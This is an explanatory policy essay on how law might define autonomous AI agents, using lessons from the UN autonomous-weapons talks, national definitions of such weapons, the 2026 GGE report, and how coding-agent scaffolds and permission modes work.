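# How to define autonomous AI agents in law: lessons from the autonomous weapons talks

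## Autonomous weapons, AI agents and what a legal definition does

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person intervening. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. The law needs definitions that separate autonomous weapons from ordinary missiles and AI agents from ordinary software. Governments have been trying to define autonomous weapons since 2014, in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They agreed on a working definition in September 2026, but that November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons.

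Lawmakers are at an earlier stage with AI agents. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, and *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found no binding definition in wide use. The weapons talks have produced twelve years of drafts and objections, and many of the objections concern words that a law on AI agents would also need, such as "autonomous", "select" and "human intervention".

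### Who a law covers, and what it demands of them

A law's definition of a technology determines which systems the law covers, and so which people and companies it applies to, but the definition does not prohibit anything by itself. Separate clauses set the obligations, such as requirements to register a system, test it or keep a person in charge of it, or a ban on building it.

In practice, people argue about a definition and its legal consequences together, and disputes about wording are often about duties that nobody has written down yet. A government may accept a very wide definition if it triggers only a reporting duty, but fight over every word if it triggers a ban. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve official definitions from states and international bodies. They cite a warning from the UN's disarmament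 research institute that each side will seek a definition that serves its aims, whatever the technical merits.

A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act gives an example of over-inclusion. It covered any software that used a listed technique and generated outputs such as predictions or recommendations. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), a critique from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, objected that this classed almost all software as AI. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives an example of under-inclusion, using definitions of AI as machines that achieve goals. These exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it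 does not achieve its goals, even though a safety regulator should worry about that car most.

The harm done by an overly broad definition depends on the obligations attached to it. In a revised paper that covers the Commission's draft, Schuett called the draft's term "AI" an "empty shell", arguing that the substance lay in the list of techniques and a second list of high-risk uses, and that the draft put almost no requirements on anything else. If Schuett is right, the critics from Deggendorf read the definition correctly but overestimated the harm it would do.

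Schuett adds four more tests. A definition should be precise enough to give a clear answer in each case, understandable to non-experts, practicable (easy to apply with information people normally have) and flexible enough to survive technical change. Some of these tests have legal force. EU law requires that people can work out their obligations, and US courts can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary readers must guess at its meaning. The tests can also conflict. Schuett rates existing definitions of AI as flexible but not precise, and they probably last for decades because they are vague.

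### The Phalanx, a weapon that fires by itself

The Phalanx, the best-known machine in the debate over autonomous weapons, is older than the debate. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. Once the crew has activated it, the system searches for incoming objects, evaluates whether each one is a threat, tracks it, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The operator supplies no input during that cycle, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The gun fires at missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute and can empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds, which leaves an officer little time to approve each burst.

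People still make decisions, but earlier. They decide where the ship goes, when to switch the gun on, and what counts as a threat. Sari writes that most participants in the weapons debate assume autonomous weapons in general work this way, with operators describing a kind of target in advance and the machine finding instances of it.

Whether the Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon depends on what "select" means. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets" with nothing more from an operator, and on a plain reading the Phalanx fits. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that systems like the Phalanx only detect targets, within parameters that a person has specified, and do not select them by their own reasoning. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, had already pointed out in an interview (Conn 2016, *The Problem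 of Defining Autonomous Weapons*) that the American wording leaves it unclear whether "select" means more than "detect".

How a crew operates the gun also matters. The current version, Block 1B, has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it, according to the manufacturer RTX's product page, *Last line of defense*. The same weapon can therefore run with or without a person checking the target.

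### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has four parts that matter for a legal definition. The first is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it can explain how to repair a program but cannot open the file. The second is the scaffold, which developers mostly call a "harness". This is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The third is the tools the model can use, such as a command line, a file editor, a web search or an email account. The fourth is permissions, the rules that determine which actions the agent may take without a person's approval. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent slightly differently. Its fourth part is the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach.

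Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps that might follow, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's equivalent product, carries out such steps. The scaffold first gives the model a long text containing the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. In Codex, this text also covers permissions, including which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here, it first requests to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model.

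The text now contains the error messages. The model's next replies are requests to search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the programmer instead of another request, which can take hundreds of rounds.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, and two runs of the same task may take different paths. A conventional script that ran the same tests every night would also act without a person present, but its author would have chosen every step in advance.

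Permission settings determine how closely a human supervises an agent, and they are easy to change. In Claude Code's manual mode, the programmer approves each file edit and each command. In auto mode, a separate program, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Recent versions start in auto mode, and the user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. The same model, with the same scaffold and task, can therefore work under step-by-step approval or unattended. Any definition that relies on "limited human direction" has to specify which setting counts. Permissions can also cover less than a user expects. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, applies only to the built-in command tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

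The scaffold affects how capable the agent is, as well as what it may do. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, cites an early result in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 48.1% of the problems on a coding test by itself and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work, beating the newer GPT-4 without such a loop. Both models are obsolete, but Liu still seems right to conclude that assessing an agent requires testing the whole system, including its permissions, and not only the model. It is therefore not obvious whose product a legal definition should describe, since one company may train the model, another may write the scaffold, and the customer may add tools and loosen the permissions.

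In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. OpenAI's Codex alone passed 20 million weekly users in August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used OpenAI's own data to show that Codex use grew fastest outside software development in the first half of the year.

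### Three families of definition

Most proposed definitions of autonomous weapons belong to one of three families, and the same families recur for AI agents.

A functional definition lists what a system does. In 2016, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and explained "select" as searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. A decision-based definition depends on whether a machine or a person makes a given decision. Germany used one in 2020 when it confined the term to weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". A capability-based definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. Canada's defence department has used one that covers systems able to "independently compose and select among various courses of action" to reach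 a goal.

Taddeo and Blanchard's collection contains all three of these examples and many hybrids. The American definition is a hybrid because it joins a capability ("can") to two functions and a clause about the operator. The differences still affect which systems a definition covers. Claude Code in manual mode runs tools and edits files, so a list of functions would cover it. A test of who decides might not, because the programmer approves each edit. A test of capability would, because the programmer can switch to auto mode with one shortcut.

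### How far the comparison between weapons and agents goes

Autonomous weapons and AI agents are most alike in structure, in that a person sets an aim, a machine acts in the world, and the person may not see the individual act until it is over. In both, autonomy comes in degrees. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has handled autonomous weapons since 2017, noted in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. Roff's study of 284 weapon systems supports this. She recorded whether each had some twenty capabilities, among them navigation, target identification and firing. Most "smart" weapons did well on moving and finding targets, but few could set goals or plan. AI agents vary by function in a similar way. Anthropic's users, for example, can let Claude read their calendar freely and still require approval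 before it sends an invitation. Switzerland told the GGE in 2018 that "what matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously," and this applies to both technologies.

Roff's results also show that the comparison is weaker for planning. Few of the weapons she studied could plan, but planning is the main purpose of an AI agent. The weapons negotiators focused mostly on how a machine recognises a target, and had less reason to consider one that works out its own intermediate steps.

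Purpose is a bigger difference between weapons and AI agents. A weapon exists to apply force, and Taddeo and Blanchard treat purpose of use as one of four essential elements of a definition. Delegates to the GGE argued at length over "select", but to "engage" a target means to attack it, and Sari found that no participant had proposed any other reading. A law on AI agents has no verb with such a specific meaning. "Taking actions" covers both deleting a company's database and renaming a photograph. Programmers use Codex to run commands on their machines, but it also has other uses. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about a fifth of its users in June 2026 were knowledge workers outside software development, who mostly used it to produce things like reports, spreadsheets and contracts.

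Definitions of autonomous weapons and AI agents also differ in who has to apply them. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a sales brochure, lists a little over 850 Phalanx systems, built for 24 nations. Navies have legal advisers and trained crews, and the gun changes slowly, with nineteen years between the first version and Block 1B. An AI agent's user may be a two-person firm that connected a new tool this morning. Schuett's test of practicability, which a weapons definition can partly ignore, is therefore a serious constraint on a definition of AI agents. A slightly too wide definition would affect millions of people instead of a couple of dozen defence ministries.

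A single state can block a text in the CCW, whereas a parliament can outvote objectors. A sound wording may therefore have failed in Geneva, so rejection there is weak evidence that a phrase would fail in a statute. Disagreement among informed people applying the same words to the same machine is better evidence. For example, the American and British readings of "select" gave different answers for the Phalanx.

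## Why the weapons talks stalled, and how far the definition was to blame

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, separate agreements attached to it. Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be the sixth protocol. Adding a protocol, like every other CCW decision, requires consensus.

The history of the talks only partly supports the common explanation that there is no treaty because governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, for example, attributes the difficulty partly to countries having no common position on how to define these weapons. Arguments about the definition took up a lot of time, but most of the governments that opposed a treaty before they had a definition still opposed one afterwards.

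### Twelve years of talks

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created the GGE, which any party can attend and which first met in 2017. Delegates call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which do not define LAWS. Two of them are that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to LAWS and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

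The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. At the December 2021 conference, many parties wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those opposed (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*). The conference told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the United Nations (2025) later restated it. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text. According to the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and it was asked to finish before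 the end of 2025 if possible. The group needed the full three years.

In 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a single draft, which he called the rolling text and kept revising as delegates argued. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where governments gave their views on the finished report, that the delegates had met formally for thirty days over the three years. (The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting.) By December 2025 the draft described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so this description was provisional.

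Support for a treaty grew meanwhile. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 70. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

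The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that delegates actually finished in the early hours of the 5th because the Chair had proposed "stopping the clock", a diplomatic device for running past a deadline. Paragraph 25 contains the first description of a LAWS that all the parties had accepted. It is officially called a "working characterization", a more tentative term than "definition".

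Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down", and many governments agreed. The final version did not mention the need for LAWS to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, although Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version had. Ireland regretted losing the passages on ethics and on new legal reviews after a weapon has changed. According to the ICRC, the report also left out bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, though both bans had broad support.

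### The November conference

The GGE left the decision about its future to the next Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Ireland and 49 other states had proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The legal news service Jurist reported that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

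On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, so delegates carried on informally to get around its veto, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening the main proposal was full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

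Supporters of a treaty gave up more and more of the text on Friday night. At one point the draft provided for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", but the presumption was later dropped. At about two on Saturday morning the text on screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

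Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Jurist reports that the GGE will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

This is a small advance on the earlier mandates. In 2021 the experts had to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". Now they have to write the instrument itself. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". But any party can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding in 2028, so the opponents of a treaty have given up very little.

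### Why some governments oppose a treaty

Russia argues that existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It also said that LAWS had big advantages that could reduce the harm from their use. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

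Turkey takes a similar view and set it out in more legal detail. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey read out its conditions for joining the consensus on the evening of 4 September, before the GGE adopted its report. It required that the report create no new obligations, that the report's references to human control add nothing to existing law, and that the group's work not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey also insisted that "must", wherever it appeared, referred only to obligations each state already had.

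Turkey had a legal reason for this caution. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on targeting and on reviewing new weapons. But states can also be subject to customary law, which consists of rules that apply to everyone because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The wording of a report that 128 governments adopt by consensus could later serve as evidence of such a rule, even though the report itself binds nobody.

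The United States put more emphasis on voluntary measures. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate under which states would tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to LAWS. In November, according to Stanciuc, it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. India also wanted more time to deliberate, and warned against stigmatising new technologies or holding back legitimate research.

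Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC complained that the report repeats general principles without giving developers and users of these weapons the specific guidance they need. Its delegate also stressed repeatedly that the old mandate was over. Panama suggested that if the GGE was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for at most five days.

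Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree about whether its general rules are specific enough to guide an engineer or a commander. The supporters seem to be right that they are not, since the United States itself listed the application of existing rules to LAWS among the questions that needed more work. It is harder to say whether the answers should be binding. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. That is a serious argument for keeping Russia and the United States in the talks, although doing so also gives them a good deal of control over the talks.

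### The case for blaming the definition

Delegates argued for years about whether the definition should include "lethal" and what "identify" added to "select". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows that the Chair issued three papers within three days in September 2025 on the definition and the functions it lists. At the preparatory meeting a year later, the United States said that agreement on a characterization "has long eluded us". It blamed this partly on fast-moving technology and partly on the need to avoid one that was too broad or too narrow.

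These arguments took up time that the group needed for other topics, and the GGE had ten days of formal meetings a year. The United States said the group had run out of time on topics including the review of modified weapons, which France listed among the elements still missing from the report. If the group had agreed on the definition earlier, its report might have been fuller.

Governments also had an interest in definitions that left out their own weapons. Britain, for example, argued that the Phalanx only detects its targets, and several national definitions require a degree of autonomy that hardly any existing weapon has. This continued until the last week, when the Chair recorded on 4 September that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define LAWS by the purpose of a system's design or by its primary function. Under such wording, a state could have excluded a weapon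 by saying that it had designed it mainly for something else.

### The same objections with and without a definition

There is little sign that agreeing on a definition changed any government's position, as it should have if the definition had been the main obstacle to a treaty. In 2021, before there was an agreed definition, opponents of a treaty included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. In November 2026, eleven weeks after the GGE adopted Paragraph 25, Russia blocked formal negotiations. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. Four of those five 2021 opponents were therefore still opposed. The fifth, India, had asked in September for more deliberation rather than negotiations.

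This is only one comparison, and a lot else changed between the two conferences, including the full-scale war in Ukraine. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a government to change its policy. But Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, and if that is true, no definition would have helped.

The wording that delegates fought over in November also suggests that the definition was not the main obstacle. "Negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" all concern what the parties would do about LAWS, rather than how to define them. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so somebody may have raised the definition there, but the accounts by Løvold, Stanciuc, Jurist and ABC News do not report this.

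The consensus rule then let a minority's objections deadlock the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. That is slightly unfair, since the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, though it deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions. They adopted it under the same rule, so consensus does not make a protocol impossible, but it does require the agreement of the states with the most to lose. This is why supporters of a ban on cluster munitions eventually negotiated their treaty outside the CCW.

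The consensus rule also affects how the majority bargains. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. In a body that voted, they could have kept the stronger text and passed it without Russia.

Opposition to a treaty may explain some of the years spent on the definition. A government that doesn't want a treaty can keep questioning the definition instead of openly rejecting a treaty. Nobody has shown that any delegation did this on purpose, but the possibility weakens the long argument over wording as evidence that the wording was the real problem.

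The definition probably explains part of the delay but very little of the result in November. Even with a different or earlier definition, a treaty would have needed the consent of Russia, which did not want one.

### The two-tier approach

The text's move to a two-tier approach probably made the definition easier to agree on. If a treaty simply bans LAWS, a navy that relies on the Phalanx has to make sure the definition excludes it. Under the two-tier approach, the definition covers a broad class of weapons, and separate clauses prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. The navy can then accept that the Phalanx is a LAWS, as long as it is in the regulated tier.

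Spain told the preparatory meeting that this structure had been a priority for many delegations from the beginning and that all of them eventually welcomed it. France, too, said that the report confirmed the split between prohibitions and regulations. On 3 September, the day before the report's adoption, the United States delegate had already said that one test of the draft was whether it both identified prohibitions and developed a regulatory framework, and that it seemed to pass, according to a transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

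The definition that followed was broad. According to the Chair, Paragraph 25 covers any system with the capability it describes, whatever its makers designed it for. The United States, which operates the Phalanx, praised the definition as flexible and clear. It probably would not have done so if every weapon covered by the definition had faced a ban. This is an inference from the structure of the text, but it fits Schuett's point that the draft AI Act's wide definition had little effect by itself.

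Under the two-tier approach, delegates still disagreed about which weapons to ban, and the opponents of new law largely got their way. Brazil said that the final report had diluted the "clear language on prohibitions" of earlier drafts. Cuba went further, listing the two-tier approach itself among the things the report failed to reflect. In November the parties dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the new mandate. They found it easier to agree on which weapons to discuss once they had put off deciding what to do about them.

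A law on AI agents could use the same structure. A parliament might define agents broadly, require little of most of them (perhaps only that each one's operator can be identified), and license or ban a few. It would do well to write these tiers and the definition together, and unlike the CCW, it could settle both by a vote.

### Agreement on a text that binds nobody

Someone who still blames the definition could reply that governments accepted Paragraph 25 only because the report does not bind them, and there is good evidence for this. When the Chair opened the final session, he reminded delegates that their task was to formulate elements without prejudging the nature of the instrument, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). On 3 September Portugal told the group that because it was not negotiating a treaty, it had "added room for flexibility". France made the same point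 about the text's status when it urged others to accept the draft.

The Chair's drafting also supports the reply. He deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He suggested that the paragraph could return in a future negotiation. Delegates argued this hard over one verb in a non-binding report, so they would presumably have argued harder over the definition in a treaty.

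But governments don't always agree to a text just because it is non-binding. The United States and China refused to back a non-binding statement on military AI at a summit in Spain, BTW Media reported. The United States also voted against a UN resolution that mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. So both governments must have found the content of Paragraph 25 at least tolerable.

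The reply also supports the original claim less than it seems to. A government that accepts certain words in a report but rejects them in a treaty is objecting to the treaty. The reply does show that the agreement on Paragraph 25 may not last. Italy described the paragraph as broad enough to allow "further refinement" in a later negotiation, and Turkey accepted it only as a description, without prejudice to future understandings.

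A definition that everyone accepts for the sake of consensus may also be a poor one. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the report at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations. Austria was talking about the whole report, but Paragraph 25 is also weak in itself. Before the adoption, the Chair had to read out how the group understood two phrases in Paragraph 25, "is capable of" and "specific group of targets". Ireland and Colombia later cited that statement along with the paragraph, which suggests they did not think the wording was clear enough alone.

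The GGE has until 2028 to write an instrument. The reply will look much stronger if governments that praised Paragraph 25 in September 2026 start asking for exceptions as soon as someone proposes a ban on part of what it covers. If they instead accept the paragraph as written and argue about the bans, the definition will have worked.

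## Definitions that require full autonomy, and scales of autonomy

Paragraph 25 is much broader than the definitions some governments took to Geneva in earlier years. China, the United Kingdom, France and Germany each applied the term only to weapons with so much autonomy that no existing weapon clearly qualified. A government that defines the term this way can call for a ban, or promise never to build such weapons, without giving up any weapon it owns or plans to buy.

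A law could grade autonomy by level instead of requiring full autonomy. The car industry has had a six-level scale since 2014, and researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents. A scale avoids a definition that no system meets, but someone, often the manufacturer, has to decide each system's level.

### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China gave the GGE a list of five basic characteristics of LAWS, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce:

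- Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough charge to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control during the entire process of executing a task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expected.

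No known weapon has all five. Wyatt notes in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that the Phalanx fails the termination test because its crew can override it. The Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can operate without human supervision, would fail on indiscriminate effect, since by Wyatt's account it can tell uniforms apart and gives a warning before it fires. The closest match is probably an old-fashioned land mine, which fails only on evolution. It kills without anyone's involvement, nobody can call it off from a distance, and it doesn't distinguish a soldier from a child.

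A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would add little to existing law. As Wyatt notes, humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can use in a discriminate way, and few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off. A few days after the paper came out, according to Lawfare, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on using LAWS. Campaigners still treated the call as a victory at first. China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to take that position.

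China's ideas were not unusual at the time. A summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, shows that delegates at the April 2018 talks discussed both a "stop button" and self-learning as possible characteristics. But China already had a more practical definition. In 2011 its army had described these weapons as ones that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets", without saying they had to be unstoppable.

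China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) keeps the five characteristics almost word for word, but uses them to define only the "unacceptable" systems that states should prohibit. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time, and each state would choose its own rules for them. A drone that does not learn and that nobody can recall after launch fits neither description. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed on a working characterization.

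### The British test of understanding

From 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In 2016 Britain told the CCW that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what its commander wanted to do "and perhaps more importantly why". By 2018 the ministry's definition also required the system to be able to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

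The Phalanx cannot understand the purpose of shooting down a missile, so it was outside the definition, as was every other weapon in service. The government could therefore say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that they were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". A member of a House of Lords committee on AI quoted this assurance in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate*. The committee had warned in 2018 of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". It called the definition "clearly out of step" with other countries' and gave the government eight months to change it, according to *Lords AI committee* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) pointed out that the assurance sounded progressive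 but put no limit on how autonomous British weapons could become.

Lawmakers who set a threshold far above current technology also can't count on it staying there. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI systems lacked the kind of understanding the British definition requires and were very unlikely to gain it. Today a programmer can tell a coding agent to fix the failing tests, and the agent will work out what the programmer wants, choose between several repairs and carry one out unsupervised. Whether this is "understanding" is an open question, and a ministry could answer it whichever way suited its plans. On a generous reading, the British definition covers an AI office assistant but not a gun that fires by itself.

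In its new Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, Britain dropped the wording and objected instead to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, by the campaign group Article 36, welcomed the change but complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything".

By August 2023, according to Article 36 (2023), Britain had also supported an American paper at the CCW that added "identify" and "with lethal force" to the US Department of Defense's definition. That December a second Lords committee asked the government to adopt the same words at home as its definition of "fully" autonomous weapons. The government had backed this wording in a joint paper, but in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) it refused to adopt it as its own policy. It argued that people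 tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests. This is unusually direct evidence that the government was worried more about the consequences of a definition than about its accuracy.

Later in 2024 Britain explained what it meant by "fully autonomous", but the new definition is nearly as empty as the old one. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Britain also maintains there that nobody can remove human responsibility for a weapon, however autonomous it is. No weapon can therefore meet the second condition, and the first depends on what the government considers appropriate. Britain again promised not to develop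 fully autonomous weapons.

### France and Germany

France's 2016 definition of autonomous weapons required a "total absence of human supervision", with no link of communication or control to the military chain of command. France stated that such weapons "do not currently exist", and expected that they would teach themselves and therefore be unpredictable.

As France interprets its own definition, it excludes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area after launch and dives at enemy radars it detects, with no operator guiding it. Read literally, "no link" might describe a Harpy in flight, but France had in mind a weapon that could choose targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. The Harpy attacks only the kinds of radar signal it was built to recognise.

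Germany's 2020 wording is narrower still, because it requires a LAWS to completely exclude people from decisions about its "employment". A person decides to launch the Harpy and to switch on the Phalanx, so neither qualifies. It is hard to think of a weapon that would, except one that goes to war without any human decision. Germany also insisted on separating LAWS from "emerging technologies" such as AI and autonomy, which it considered usable in full compliance with international law, and everything the German armed forces were likely to buy fell into this second category.

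Both governments changed their approach in 2021 but kept the high threshold. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) divided lethal weapons into "fully" autonomous ones, which set their own objectives or rewrite their own mission without human validation, and "partially" autonomous ones, to which a commander hands critical functions such as identification and engagement within a fixed framework. France proposed renouncing the first group and requiring legal reviews, testing and training for the second. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) added more specific duties for weapons below the top category, including limits in time and space, human approval of any substantial change to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon unless that was technically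 impossible.

The top category was still empty, but this mattered less because most of the duties applied to the category below it. However, France also excluded "automated" systems from both categories, so the dispute over the threshold remained, now over whether a system was automated or partially autonomous. The duties apply to the Phalanx if it is partially autonomous but not if it is merely automated, and Taddeo and Blanchard quote the ICRC's view that there is no clear technical distinction between the two.

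In September 2025 France and Germany were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's rolling text. Britain and China are not on the list of those states in Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The December version of the rolling text describes a LAWS in terms that probably cover both the Phalanx and the Harpy, so France and Germany seem to have ended up willing to negotiate about weapons that already exist.

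### What the twelve definitions have in common

Taddeo and Blanchard compared these four definitions with those of Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, NATO and the ICRC. They found four recurring features: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of the weapon. Few definitions had all four. Only the French and Chinese definitions included learning, for example, and those of Canada, Israel, Germany and the UK did not specify a purpose. Israel's was barely a definition, because most of it was a warning against describing weapons as "deciding" anything.

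One of the twelve definitions suggests that a definition can include a demanding condition and still be useful. In 2017 the Netherlands described a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. That last condition resembles China's termination test, but the Harpy seems to fit the Dutch definition well. No weapon fits China's definition because it requires five conditions at once, including one that existing law already prohibits and one that no weapon meets.

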